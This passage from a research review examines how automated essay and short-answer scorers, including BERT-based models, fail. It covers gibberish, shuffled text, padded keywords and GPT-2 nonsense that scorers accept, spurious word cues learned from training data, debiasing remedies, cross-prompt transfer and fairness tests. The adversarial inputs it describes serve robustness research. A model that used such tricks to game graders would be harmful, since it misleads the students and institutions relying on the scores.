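Shuffling the sentences changed the attributions by less than 0.002%, and shuffling individual words had similar results. The researchers concluded that the models behave like bag-of-words models, which record the words in a text but not their order.

A word-deletion test supports this conclusion. The researchers removed the words with the lowest attributions first, and the BERT-based model kept 95% of its original QWK with a quarter of the words gone. The other two models kept as much with even more words removed. The study's two expert raters often commented that they could not understand the altered essays. The test also suggests that the attributions are fairly accurate, since removing words with low attributions had little effect on QWK.

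The attributions to BERT's markers are less informative because every essay has the same markers, so they cannot by themselves explain differences in score. Among ordinary words, the BERT-based model gave high attributions to "the", "to" and "and". SkipFlow's highest attributions for an essay on library censorship included the relevant words "offensive" and "censorship".

Singla and colleagues found that rare words in BABEL essays, such as "legerdemain" and "propinquity", had negative attributions, while more common ones such as "celebration" had positive ones. The models thus seem to have scored these essays well despite their rare vocabulary, whereas Kabra and colleagues had taken the high scores as a sign that models reward obscure words. Unlike these models, e-rater was designed to treat sophisticated vocabulary as a sign of good writing.

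Adding a false statement to the start of one essay did not lower its score either. The score rose by one point out of 30 with SkipFlow and the BERT-based model and stayed the same with the memory network. Statements such as "the world is flat" had positive attributions if they came at the beginning.

Attributions also help explain why a few added words could raise scores so much. For one ASAP prompt about the mood of a memoir, adding three abstract nouns that suit the topic raised SkipFlow's score for every essay, by an average of half the scale. Such added words had about three times the attribution of words in a normal essay. This is compatible with the bag-of-words explanation, because if context has little effect on a model's scores, a word adds about the same amount wherever it appears.

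Attributions may not match the words a person would point to. Lottridge, Ormerod and Jafari describe a test on crisis alerts, which flag responses that suggest a student is in trouble. Integrated gradients and human annotators each marked the words behind each alert, and they agreed with a kappa of .37, compared with .71 between two human annotators. The gap could mean that the method is inaccurate or that the model relies on different words than people do.

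### Worthless short answers

Nonsense raises a different problem in content scoring, where a correct answer can be very short and badly spelled. For example, *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (2025) deals with attempts to game the scoring of medical tests, where the whole answer may be the name of a disease.

Ding and colleagues made 25,000 worthless answers to the ten ASAP short-answer questions, using 25 methods. The simplest produced random letters or words. Others combined fragments of real answers or general English text, listed nouns from the topic, or shuffled the words of correct answers. One used GPT-2, an early language model, to write fluent text without the right content.

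They tested two scorers. The first was a support vector machine, a type of classifier, that used 10,000 character sequences, 10,000 word sequences and answer length. The second was a recurrent network that received word and character vectors. Neither was a fine-tuned transformer or a model built on designed features.

| | Sequence classifier | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| QWK on real answers | .67 | .77 |
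| Worthless answers rejected, average | 77% | 53% |
| Question with the worst result on random letters | 2 | 10 |
| Random-letter answers accepted on that question | Over 90% | Over 90% |

The classifier rejected more worthless answers of every type than the network did. Both rejected fewer answers made from students' own vocabulary than from general English, and longer fragments of real answers were harder to reject than shorter ones.

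Shuffled correct answers were the hardest for the classifier, and one of the systems accepted up to 60% of them. Some of these acceptances may not be clear mistakes, as accepting random letters would be, because a shuffled short answer can still contain the right facts in a recognisable form.

The classifier scored the random string "nswvtnvakgxpm" as a fully correct answer to question 2, which is about an experiment on stretching plastics. Three letter pairs in the string were among the strongest signs of a correct answer: "ns", which occurs in "constant"; "nv", which occurs in "investigation"; and "kg", the unit of weight. A random string contains few sequences that the classifier uses, so three favourable ones can decide the result, whereas in a real answer they would be among hundreds, some of which count against a high score.

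Character sequences allow the model to recognise "bambboo" as a probable misspelling of "bamboo", because the two words share sequences such as "bam" and "amb". Ding and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which similar scorers performed about as well even with spelling errors in up to half of each answer. The same tolerance can lead the model to give credit for random letters. One remedy they tried was to remove these features, but this also makes the model less fair to students who spell badly.

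The network's errors are harder to trace. It summarised each answer by taking the highest value that any word produced at each position in the vector. A few words with high values can therefore dominate the summary wherever they appear in the answer, which might explain why the network accepted so many answers that were only fragments or lists.

### The same kind of classifier in four languages

In *A Multilingual Dataset of Adversarial Attacks to Automatic Content Scoring Systems* (2024), Laarmann-Quante, Chandler and colleagues trained classifiers with the same kinds of features on answers in English, German, French and Spanish. They used three of the ASAP questions and generated 468,000 worthless answers. The table shows the results on question 2 for answers made of random single words from the question's text.

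| Training answers | Human score of 0 | QWK on real answers | Worthless answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, students, full set | 13% | .49 | 76% |
| English, students, sample of 300 | 14% | .35 | 15% |
| English, crowd workers | 59% | .15 | 96% |
| German | 32% | .49 | 33% |
| French | 41% | .67 | 40% |
| Spanish | 28% | .46 | 25% |

The classifier with the lowest QWK rejected the most worthless answers, but probably not because it was better at recognising them. In its training data, 59% of the answers had a score of 0, so it may have given 0 to most answers it could not interpret. A program that gave every answer a 0 would have a perfect rejection rate, so the rejection rate is useful only together with the accuracy on real answers, as Ding and colleagues also argue.

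By contrast, the classifier trained on the sample of 300 English answers accepted practically all the nonsense made from general English on questions 2 and 10, and even nonsense in German, French and Spanish, languages that were not in its training data. The researchers suspect that it had too few examples with a score of 0 to learn what a wrong answer looks like. Yet its QWK on question 10 was .56, the same as that of the classifier trained on crowd workers' answers, which rejected most of the same nonsense.

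Rejection also depended on the question. The German classifier rejected every answer made from the question's own text on question 1, about a third on question 2, and less than half on question 10. Other kinds of nonsense produced different patterns, so an average over questions or methods is a poor guide to how a particular scorer will behave.

The classifier trained on the full set of English student answers did not repeat the "nswvtnvakgxpm" failure. On question 2, it rejected at least 94% of the answers made from random characters or short character sequences, whereas Ding and colleagues' classifier had accepted over 90% of the random-letter answers it was given. The two teams used similar features and the same source of answers, but different software with default settings. This kind of failure can therefore depend on technical details unrelated to the general design.

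Laarmann-Quante and colleagues also inserted common adjectives into answers that human raters had given a 0. The classifier trained on the full English set rejected only 45% of the altered answers on question 2 and 34% on question 10. The adjectives may not have caused all of these errors, since the classifier might have accepted some of the original answers too.

They took this method from Filighera, Ochs and colleagues (2023), who found that adding adjectives and adverbs to wrong answers made a transformer more likely to accept them. In Willms and Padó (2022), which they also cite, repeating a wrong answer once or twice could have the same effect. So transformers and sequence classifiers share at least some weaknesses in content scoring. But because the studies used different answers, their results cannot show which kind of model is more vulnerable.

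## How models learn irrelevant correlations from training data

A model learns to use an irrelevant cue when the cue reduces its errors on the training responses. Both an n-gram model and a fine-tuned transformer can learn to reward a particular word in this way. A model built only on designed features cannot reward the word itself, but it can reward other properties of the responses that contain it. Most controlled experiments on this subject use film or product reviews, online comments, or pairs of sentences, and very few use scored responses.

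### How an irrelevant word gets a weight

Suppose a training set has 2,000 responses on whether schools should open later, and human raters scored half of them high and half low. The word "Denver" occurs in 200 responses and is more common in the high-scoring ones. Mentioning Denver doesn't make an argument better. The word is more common in high-scoring responses only because a class of strong writers in that city wrote many of them.

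| | High | Low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "Denver" | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Without "Denver" | 840 | 960 | 1,800 |

The simplest word-count classifier for these data is a logistic regression with one input, $x$, which is 1 if the response contains "Denver" and 0 if it does not. It estimates the probability $p$ of a high score from

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + wx$$

The best-fitting values of $b$ and $w$ reproduce the proportions in the table. For responses without the word, $b$ = ln(840/960) = −0.13. For responses with it, $b + w$ = ln(160/40) = 1.39, so $w$ = 1.52. Adding "Denver" to a response raises its estimated probability of a high score from 47% to 80% and multiplies the odds by an odds ratio of 4.6.

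Training reaches this weight in small steps. If the classifier starts by giving every response a probability of 0.5, each of the 160 high-scoring Denver responses pushes the weight up by 0.5, and each of the 40 low-scoring ones pushes it down by 0.5. The pushes total 80 up and 20 down, so the weight rises. When the probability for Denver responses reaches 0.8, the pushes are 160 × 0.2 = 32 up and 40 × 0.8 = 32 down, so they cancel and the weight stops rising.

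A real classifier has many inputs, and the weight of each depends on the others. Suppose half of the 2,000 responses give a developed reason, and 90% of these get high scores, compared with 10% of the rest. If 175 of the 200 responses containing "Denver" give a developed reason, we would expect 157.5 + 2.5 = 160 high scores among them even if the word made no difference. A classifier would then give "Denver" a weight near zero if it could measure developed reasons, but would still give it 1.52 if it couldn't.

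Rare words can also get weights by chance. In a balanced training set, an irrelevant word that occurs in five responses has a 1 in 32 chance of occurring only in high-scoring ones. Among 1,000 such words, about 31 would look like perfect predictors of a high score.

Wang and Culotta found that a logistic regression trained on sentences from film reviews gave large weights to irrelevant words. "Spielberg" and "animated" had strong positive weights, as did relevant words such as "enjoyable" and "masterpiece". The surname of Steven Seagal, an actor in martial-arts films, counted more heavily against a film than the word "failure".

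To separate spurious words from genuine ones, they compared sentences that were similar except for the word in question. For each sentence $s$ containing the word $w$, they used BERT's vectors to find the sentence $s^*$ with the most similar context and a different word. The estimated effect of the word is the average difference between the two labels:

$$\tau_w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s \,\ni\, w}\left(y_s - y_{s^*}\right)$$

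In the invented example, a matched pair might contain "students in Denver are tired" and "students in Boston are tired". If such pairs usually have the same score, the city probably doesn't matter.

Good matches are often unavailable, so Wang and Culotta trained a second classifier that also used the closeness of the matches as an input. They tested it on words that people had labelled as spurious or genuine. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random spurious word above a random genuine one, was between .66 and .82 on two sentiment and two toxicity datasets. Chance is .50, so the method is useful but makes many mistakes.

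Removing the most suspicious words from the original classifier raised AUC on sentences where the spurious word pointed to the wrong label, by up to .20 for film reviews and .30 for reviews of Kindle books. It lowered AUC by about .20 on sentences where the word pointed to the right label. Sentences of the second kind were more common, so overall performance declined.

### The argument for designed features

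If the trouble comes from giving a model every word, one answer is to give it only measurements that people have chosen. The argument is:

1. A model can use only the cues that its features express.
2. The designers left irrelevant cues out of the features.
3. Therefore, the model cannot rely on irrelevant cues.

A model whose features stay fixed during training cannot respond to a change in the text that leaves those features unchanged. For example, replacing "Denver" with "Boston", which also has six letters, does not change the number of words, the average word length or the number of errors. A score based only on these measurements therefore stays the same, whatever the model's weights.

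This protection is weaker in a model that also compares vocabularies, as e-rater does, and an n-gram feature for "Denver" removes it completely.

The second premise is harder to defend. Designers can choose a feature that is itself spurious, as they may do with length. A feature can also stand in for a cue that the designers left out. Suppose the Denver class has learned to use many transition words, such as "furthermore", and the model counts transitions. In a linear regression that has no information about the class, the weight of a transition is

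$$b = \beta + \gamma\delta$$

Here $\beta$ is the real effect of a transition on the score, $\gamma$ is how many more points the Denver class scores than other students who use as many transitions, and $\delta$ is how much the share of Denver students rises with each extra transition. If $\beta$ is 0, $\gamma$ is 0.6 points and $\delta$ is 0.05, the weight is 0.03. A student in another city who adds ten pointless transitions then gains 0.3 points, even though the model has no feature for the city.

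Leaving out a feature also achieves little if a closely correlated feature remains. In *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers*, Gao, Gales and Knill (2026) examined spoken responses by learners of English. The number of words in a response had a rank correlation of .95 with the number of distinct words, and the two predicted human scores about equally well (.66 and .68). Dropping the word count but keeping the number of distinct words would therefore remove very little information about length.

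Bansal and Sharma tested omission more directly by deleting a suspected cue from the input text, although they used BERT instead of a feature-based model. In film reviews, the cue was a rating of 7, 8 or 9 out of 10. Deleting it raised BERT's accuracy from 6% to 79% on negative reviews that contained such a rating. In online comments, the cue was the word "kill", which often occurs in toxic (abusive or threatening) comments. Deleting it raised accuracy from 6% to only 15% on non-toxic comments that contained the word. The comments that BERT still misclassified probably contained other words that it associated with toxicity.

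Restricting the features can also exclude relevant cues. Wang and Culotta tried a classifier that used only words from published lists of about 2,700 positive and 5,100 negative terms. It performed .05 to .2 worse than their method. The lists did not include "typo", which suggests a negative review when the product is an electronic book, and a word list cannot distinguish praise for a film's jokes from a complaint that the film "is a joke".

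The argument therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that designed features prevent a model from rewarding a particular word that none of them measures. The model can still reward other irrelevant properties.

### Can pretraining protect a transformer?

A transformer receives "Denver" as part of its input. Training on the same errors that raised the word's weight in the logistic regression can adjust the whole network so that the word changes the pooled vector and raises the score.

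But a transformer may also be able to recognise a developed reason, which would make "Denver" less useful for predicting the score. Some researchers argue that pretraining makes such intended cues easier to learn. If so, a few counterexamples, such as the 40 low-scoring Denver responses, may be enough to teach the model not to rely on the word.

The main early evidence comes from *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020). Like Joshi and colleagues' RoBERTa, the models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the spurious cue was again the number of words the two sentences share. This cue usually predicts the right label in the training set, MNLI, but a second test set, HANS, contains pairs for which it is misleading.

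| Model | Accuracy on MNLI | Accuracy on HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% |

Without pretraining, BERT's accuracy on HANS was at chance. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on about ten times as much text as BERT, did best. Yet only 727 of the 393,000 training pairs were full counterexamples, in which the first sentence contains every word of the second but the second does not follow from it.

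To test whether these few pairs mattered, the researchers removed pairs in which the second sentence did not follow from the first, starting with those that shared the most words. Once they had removed 6.4% of the data, most of the pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not cause a similar drop. Pretraining had thus helped the models learn from counterexamples, but they still needed some in the training data.

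Pretraining also helped much less on a harder task, recognising whether two questions mean the same thing. The training set had 247 counterexamples, pairs of questions with the same words but different meanings. On a test set of such pairs, BERT-base reached 36.1% accuracy, compared with 40.6% for a model without pretraining. Models trained directly on about 12,000 examples like those in the test sets quickly reached 100% accuracy on HANS but only about 90% on the question pairs. Recognising a well-developed argument is probably at least as hard as recognising matching questions, so 40 counterexamples may not be enough for an essay scorer.

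The length of training also matters. Accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Developers who stop training a scoring model when QWK on a random validation set stops improving may therefore stop too early for the counterexamples to have their full effect.

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tried to predict how many counterexamples a model needs. They expected the number to depend on how easily the model can extract the intended cue from a text, relative to the spurious one. As a measure of difficulty, they used minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to transmit the correct labels for a cue using a model that learns to predict them along the way. The model learns an easy cue quickly, so few bits are needed. For a spurious cue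 $s$ and an intended cue $t$, the relative ease of the intended cue is

$$\frac{\mathrm{MDL}(s)}{\mathrm{MDL}(t)}$$

The models had to judge whether sentences were grammatical. The researchers built 20 datasets in which grammatical sentences also had an irrelevant property, such as a particular word or greater length. They varied the share of counterexamples from 0% to 50% and recorded the smallest share at which a model solved the task almost perfectly. This share tended to be smaller when the intended cue was easier to learn relative to the irrelevant one (rank correlation −.82 for BERT and −.67 for T5, another pretrained transformer). When the intended cue was the easier one, T5 learned to use it even without counterexamples.

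The study suggests that pretraining helps when it has made the intended cue easy to extract. It doesn't show that this ease was the cause, as the researchers acknowledge, because they did not vary how easy a cue was to extract and then repeat the training. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) reports that RoBERTa relied more on grammatical cues than on superficial ones only after a large amount of pretraining.

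Lovering and colleagues also found in pilot tests that standard bag-of-words models could not solve their tasks. This illustrates a drawback of designed features, since a model cannot learn to use a cue that its features do not represent, however many counterexamples it is trained on.

### More recent tests of pretraining and data size

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested whether models with better pretraining still depend on spurious cues. They used a language model to generate a list of superficial patterns in MNLI, and statistical tests to select ten that predicted a label. They then edited sentences to remove a pattern without changing the correct answer. If the edit lowered a classifier's probability for the associated label, they counted the classifier as relying on the pattern.

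Fine-tuned BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and fine-tuned RoBERTa on six. One pattern had an odds ratio of 10, more than twice that of "Denver", yet neither model relied on it. A transformer therefore does not necessarily rely on a strong correlation in its training data. The edits often removed several patterns together, so each measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of a single pattern.

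RoBERTa, the better pretrained model, depended less than BERT on some cues, but it had no advantage in classifying toxic comments, where mentions of groups such as religious or ethnic minorities can become cues for toxicity. The researchers divided the test comments by label and by the group mentioned. The lowest accuracy on any subset was 59.0% for BERT and 55.7% for RoBERTa.

The amount of scored training data may matter as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A rule $r$ costs $L(r)$ bits to describe, plus an average of $D(r)$ extra bits for each label that it predicts imperfectly. With $N$ training examples, the total is

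$$J(r) = L(r) + N\,D(r)$$

With little data, the cheapest rule wins. With more data, a complicated rule becomes worthwhile if it predicts better. The change happens at

$$N^* = \frac{L(r_2)-L(r_1)}{D(r_1)-D(r_2)}$$

where $r_1$ is the simple rule and $r_2$ the complicated one.

In the invented example, knowing whether a response contains "Denver" saves about 0.03 bits per response. Specifying one word from a vocabulary of 30,000 takes about 15 bits, so a rule based on the word saves more bits than it takes to describe after about 490 responses. Knowing whether the response gives a developed reason saves 0.53 bits per response. If a rule based on developed reasons takes 500 bits to describe, it becomes better than the "Denver" rule at about 970 responses. A learner of this kind would use neither rule with 300 responses, the "Denver" rule with 700, and the developed-reason rule with 2,000.

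However, more data is not always safer, because a very large training set can make it worthwhile for a model to learn a complicated irrelevant rule, such as a combination of phrases that identifies the Denver class. Marty and colleagues found both changes in neural networks that classified images of handwritten digits. They did not test text, and a real transformer may follow the theory only roughly.

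### Irrelevant words planted in training data

Planting a spurious cue lets researchers control how common it is. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) added actors' names to film reviews so that a name predicted whether a review was positive or negative. When the names occurred in 1% of the training data, the model misclassified every test review in which the name pointed to the wrong label. Names in only 0.1% of the data still had a significant effect, even if they sometimes appeared with the other label. "Denver" occurs in 10% of the invented responses, so it would be common enough for a model to learn.

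Transformers can also pick up cues other than single words. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) reports that fine-tuned BERT learned to rely on planted correlations between a text's label and its style or a concept it mentions. Its accuracy fell sharply on test sets that reversed the correlations. The effect weakened as the training data became more balanced.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) selected Amazon reviews so that every training review with the word "book" was positive and every one with "movie" was negative, and fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on them. The model's accuracy was 95.7% on test reviews with the same bias, but 53.3% on ordinary reviews that contained one of the two words. The same model trained on unbiased reviews reached 95.6% on the ordinary ones.

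The researchers compared word vectors before and after fine-tuning. At first, the nearest neighbours of "movie" included "film" and "music", and those of "book" included "store" and "library". After fine-tuning, "movie" was close to "flawed" and "disappointing", and "book" was close to "perfect" and "remarkable". Fine-tuning had moved two neutral words towards words that express an opinion.

They measured this movement by comparing a word's 100 nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning. A model trained on unbiased reviews estimated how positive each neighbour was, and they averaged the differences. On a scale from 0 to 100, the result for "movie" was 67.4 after biased training and 0.09 after unbiased training. For "film", which they had not made a cue, it was 0.03 in both cases. They gave the network each word alone, so the comparison does not show how context changes a word's vector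 in a full review.

If the damage comes from changes to the pretrained network, limiting these changes should reduce it. Chew and colleagues tried four ways to do this. One froze the network and trained only the final classification layer. Two allowed fine-tuning but added a penalty for moving away from the original network, either in its token vectors or in its weights. The penalty on weights is

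$$\lambda\sum_i\left(\theta_i-\theta_i^{0}\right)^2$$

where $\theta_i^0$ is a weight before fine-tuning, $\theta_i$ is its current value and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The fourth method, prompt-tuning, froze the network but trained some extra input vectors along with the classification layer.

| Training of RoBERTa | Reviews with the same bias | Ordinary reviews with "book" or "movie" |
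|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 95.7% | 53.3% |
| Frozen network | 89.5% | 77.3% |
| Penalty on changes in token vectors | 92.9% | 85.7% |
| Penalty on changes in weights | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Prompt-tuning | 94.2% | 92.9% |
| Standard fine-tuning, unbiased data | 94.8% | 95.6% |

The results were similar on toxic comments, where the planted cue was the word "people". Standard fine-tuning reached 50.3% on ordinary comments containing it, and the penalty on weights raised this to 80.9%. None of the four methods requires developers to know the spurious cue in advance.

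These remedies might reduce accuracy more in essay scoring than in sentiment classification. A pretrained network already separates positive words from negative ones, so it needs few changes to classify sentiment. It may need more to score essays, since freezing BERT lowered its agreement with human scores in Mayfield and Black's comparison. The frozen network's better result on ordinary reviews also confirms that a fine-tuned transformer can depend on a spurious cue much more than a frozen one trained on the same data.

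### Controlling how much a cue counts

Bansal and Sharma's remedy does require a list of suspected cues, but it can reduce a cue's influence without removing it. It first estimates how much the cue should affect the label. Asking an ordinary trained model is unreliable, because the model may already give the cue too much weight. They therefore correct the model's estimate using its errors:

$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i\left[g(X_i,1)-g(X_i,0)\right] + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \alpha(Z_i)\left[Y_i-g(Z_i)\right]$$

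Here $Z_i$ is the full text, $X_i$ is the text apart from the cue, $Y_i$ is the label and $g$ is the model. The first part is the model's estimate of the effect. In the second part, $\alpha$ gives errors more weight when the presence or absence of the cue is unlikely given the rest of the text, for example when "Denver" appears in a response unlike those of the Denver class. In one test with BERT and a known effect of 50 percentage points, the uncorrected estimate was off by 17.4 points and the corrected one by 1.5.

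The next step is to copy each training text, adding the cue if it was missing and removing it if it was present, and to give each copy a label that fits the estimated effect. Suppose the estimate for "Denver" is zero, so every copy keeps its original score. The 1,800 responses without the word now have copies with it, 840 high-scoring and 960 low-scoring. Including the original 200, 1,000 high-scoring and 1,000 low-scoring responses now contain "Denver", and the classifier's best weight for the word is zero.

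The results with BERT were less complete. The next table gives accuracy on the film reviews with ratings. The last column averages accuracy across four groups of reviews, defined by whether the review was positive and whether it contained a high rating.

| Training of BERT | All reviews | Negative reviews with a high rating | Average of four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.0% | 5.8% | 56.3% |
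| Rating deleted from the text | 78.7% | 79.4% | 76.8% |
| Copies with the estimated effect | 89.4% | 15.3% | 63.4% |
| Copies with an effect of zero | 89.3% | 33.3% | 68.0% |

Adding the copies preserved overall accuracy, but BERT still misclassified most negative reviews with a high rating. Deleting the rating corrected far more of these errors but lowered overall accuracy by about ten points, because the rating is usually right. The estimated-effect method raised accuracy on non-toxic comments containing "kill" only from 5.8% to 10.1%. It is also easier to apply to single words than to length, which is hard to change by itself.

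In scoring, Gao and colleagues dealt with length by changing the training objective. They point out that designers of a feature-based model can reduce the weight of a length feature directly. A fine-tuned transformer has no separate weight for length, but developers can still calculate the length of each response and penalise scores that follow it too closely. The researchers minimised

$$-\rho(\hat{y},y) + \lambda\,\rho(\hat{y},z)$$

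where $\rho$ is a rank correlation, $\hat{y}$ the machine's scores, $y$ the human scores and $z$ the length. They tested two fine-tuned models on the learners' spoken responses. ModernBERT scored transcripts, and wav2vec 2.0, a transformer for audio, scored recordings. With ordinary training, both followed length more closely than the human scores did. The penalty brought the correlations closer to the human level, and a stronger penalty reduced them further but made the scores less accurate.

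A model whose scores correlate somewhat more strongly with word count than human scores do is not necessarily flawed, because human scores contain random error, which weakens their correlation with other variables. If human scores had a reliability of .80 and a correlation of .66 with word count, a model that predicted the error-free scores perfectly would have a correlation of about .66/√.80 = .74. Forcing that correlation down to .66 would make the model less accurate. A lower correlation also does not prove that the model relies less on length.

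No published experiment appears to have planted the same irrelevant cue in the training data of both a fine-tuned transformer and a model with designed features. The result would depend largely on the cue. If the cue were a single word such as "Denver", a feature-based model with no features that measure vocabulary would avoid relying on it only because it could not detect it. A fairer test would use a property that both models can detect, such as the number of transition words, and make it equally predictive in both training sets. It would then add or remove transitions in new responses and compare how much the two models' scores change.

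## New writing prompts, other groups of writers and AI-written essays

A cue that predicted scores in training may stop predicting them when the writing prompt changes, different people write the essays, or an AI writes them. Fine-tuned transformers agree much less with human raters when they are trained on one prompt and score another. In one large study, a model built on designed features did well on new prompts, but it had been trained on eleven other prompts rather than one. E-rater gives AI-written essays higher scores than human raters do. No published study appears to have tested a fine-tuned transformer on the same essays.

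### Topic words on a new prompt

Suppose a model learns only from responses about whether schools should open later. Students who mention a lack of energy in the morning tend to develop a reason, so the model learns to reward the word "energy". If the next prompt asks whether towns should build solar farms, nearly every response contains "energy", and weak responses gain as much as strong ones. Other rewarded words, such as "sleep", rarely occur, so they no longer help separate good responses from bad.

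A model that uses only designed features avoids this problem but can have others. For example, a word-count weight fitted to short responses may be too large for a prompt that calls for long ones.

Bexte, Ding and Horbach (2025), in *Increasing the Generalizability of Similarity-Based Essay Scoring Through Cross-Prompt Training*, measured how much performance a fine-tuned transformer loses on new prompts. They warn that a model trained only on the PERSUADE prompt "The Face on Mars" might treat "aliens" and "Mars" as important words. They fine-tuned a separate Longformer for each prompt, using 800 essays per prompt from PERSUADE and 560 from ASAP. They then tested each model on its own prompt and on the other prompts in the same dataset.

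They also tried a second design, which compares the new essay with a reference essay whose score is known and predicts the difference between the two scores. The table shows average QWK.

| Longformer trained on one prompt | PERSUADE, same prompt | PERSUADE, other prompts | ASAP, same prompt | ASAP, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the score | .76 | .60 | .71 | .33 |
| Predicts the difference from a reference essay | .75 | .60 | .77 | .44 |

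The larger drop on ASAP is hard to interpret because its prompts use different score scales, while PERSUADE uses a single scale. The researchers converted all the ASAP scores to a scale from 0 to 3 for the first design, but a 2 on one prompt may not represent the same quality as a 2 on another.

Half of the PERSUADE prompts ask students to write about a source text, and the drop was larger for these. Models trained on one source-based prompt fell from .76 to .59 on other source-based prompts, while models trained on a prompt without a source fell from .77 to .69 on others of that type. This fits the explanation about topic words, since students who write about a source tend to borrow its vocabulary, but the experiment did not isolate vocabulary from other differences between the prompts.

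Bexte and colleagues then trained the second design on several prompts at once. In one version, both essays in each training pair answered the same prompt, and in the other they answered different prompts. Essays paired across prompts always differ in topic, so that difference is less useful for predicting which essay is better. With the same number of training pairs, pairing across prompts consistently improved agreement on new prompts, in the most extreme case from .26 to .55. It also improved agreement on the prompts used in training, so the model did not need prompt-specific cues to score those essays well.

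### Nine models on the same essays

*Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring* (Yang, Raković and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest comparison of accuracy and fairness. It covers nine models and uses the 20,626 PERSUADE essays that came with full information about the students, written on 12 prompts. Five models were trained and tested on essays from the same prompt, with five-fold cross-validation. The other four were trained on eleven prompts and tested on the twelfth.

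Several of the models are support vector machines (SVMs) that take designed features as input. SVM (Full) also uses n-grams and essay length. SVM (Reduced) omits these and keeps features that should matter on any prompt, such as grammar errors, readability and sentence length.

| Model | Design | Scored prompt | Mean QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (3 layers) | Fine-tuned transformer, first three layers only | Same | .811 |
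| CNN-LSTM-ATT | Neural network without a transformer | Same | .789 |
| R²BERT | Fine-tuned transformer that also learns to rank essays | Same | .777 |
| SkipFlow | Recurrent network | Same | .739 |
| SVM (Full) | Designed features and n-grams | Same | .733 |
| SVM (Reduced) | Designed features | New | .744 |
| PAES | Neural network and designed features | New | .680 |
| RankSVM | Designed features, learns to rank essays | New | .579 |
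| TDNN | RankSVM followed by a recurrent network | New | .450 |

SVM (Reduced) agreed with human raters slightly more closely on new prompts than SVM (Full) did on prompts in its training data. On four of the eight prompts with published results, SVM (Reduced) also beat R²BERT, which was trained on essays from the prompt it scored. Designed features can therefore transfer well from one prompt to another.

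But SVM (Reduced) also had more than ten times as many training essays as the same-prompt models, because it was trained on all the other prompts. For the same reason, its .744 is not comparable with the Longformer's .60 on new PERSUADE prompts, which came from models trained on 800 essays on one prompt.

SVM (Reduced) may also still respond to length. According to the appendix to *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring*, several of its features are counts, such as the number of commas or connectives.

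The two combined models try to avoid topic words in different ways. Ridley, He and colleagues (2020), in *Prompt Agnostic Essay Scorer*, developed PAES because models trained on one prompt rely heavily on prompt-specific knowledge. PAES replaces each word with its part of speech, so "aliens" becomes a noun, and adds designed features. TDNN uses RankSVM to find the best and worst essays on the new prompt, then trains a recurrent network on them as if RankSVM's scores were correct. If RankSVM makes many mistakes, the network learns those mistakes, which may be why TDNN did so badly on some prompts. Its QWK was .73 on one prompt and .09 on another.

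Another way of combining the two approaches is to give a language model measurements of the essay along with its text. *Improve LLM-based Automatic Essay Scoring with Linguistic Features* (Hou, Ciuba and Li, 2025) did this with Mistral 7B, without training it on scored essays. On ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners on 29 prompts, adding three measurements raised QWK from .454 to .481. All three count particular kinds of words, so they rise with essay length, and the researchers told the model that higher values usually mean a higher score. The improvement may therefore come from rewarding longer essays. The study also included a fine-tuned BERT, but trained and tested it only on ASAP.

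Researchers often test scoring models on the same prompts they trained them on, so claims about new prompts need checking. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) gives the example of two fine-tuned GPT models with a QWK of .81, whose training and test essays answered the same eight prompts. In *Cross-Prompt Automated Essay Scoring of Multiple Traits*, Li and Ng (2026) write that there has been little analysis of why the best cross-prompt scorers work.

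### Fairness in the nine-model study

Yang and colleagues compared students by gender, race, economic status, disability and whether they were learning English. For each student, let $S$ be the machine's score, $H$ the human score and $g$ the student's group. The study used four measures:

- **Overall score accuracy (OSA)** is the share of the variance in $(S-H)^2$ that $g$ explains. It is high if the machine makes larger errors for one group.
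- **Overall score difference (OSD)** is the share of the variance in $S-H$ that $g$ explains. It is high if the machine scores one group too generously, compared with the other.
- **Conditional score difference (CSD)** is the extra share of the variance in $S-H$ that $g$ explains once $H$ is taken into account. It concerns differences between students with the same human score.
- **Mean absolute error difference (MAED)** is the difference between the two groups' average error, in points, ignoring the direction of the errors.

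For the first three, the researchers reported how many of the 12 prompts had a statistically significant result. The table gives these counts for economic status, where bias was most common. The last column gives the total across all five student characteristics, out of 180 tests per model.

| Model | OSA | OSD | CSD | Significant results in 180 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Same prompt* | | | | |
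| BERT (3 layers) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| CNN-LSTM-ATT | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| R²BERT | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| SkipFlow | 10 | 10 | 2 | 61 |
| SVM (Full) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| *New prompt* | | | | |
| SVM (Reduced) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| PAES | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| RankSVM | 2 | 4 | 0 | 19 |
| TDNN | 0 | 4 | 2 | 18 |

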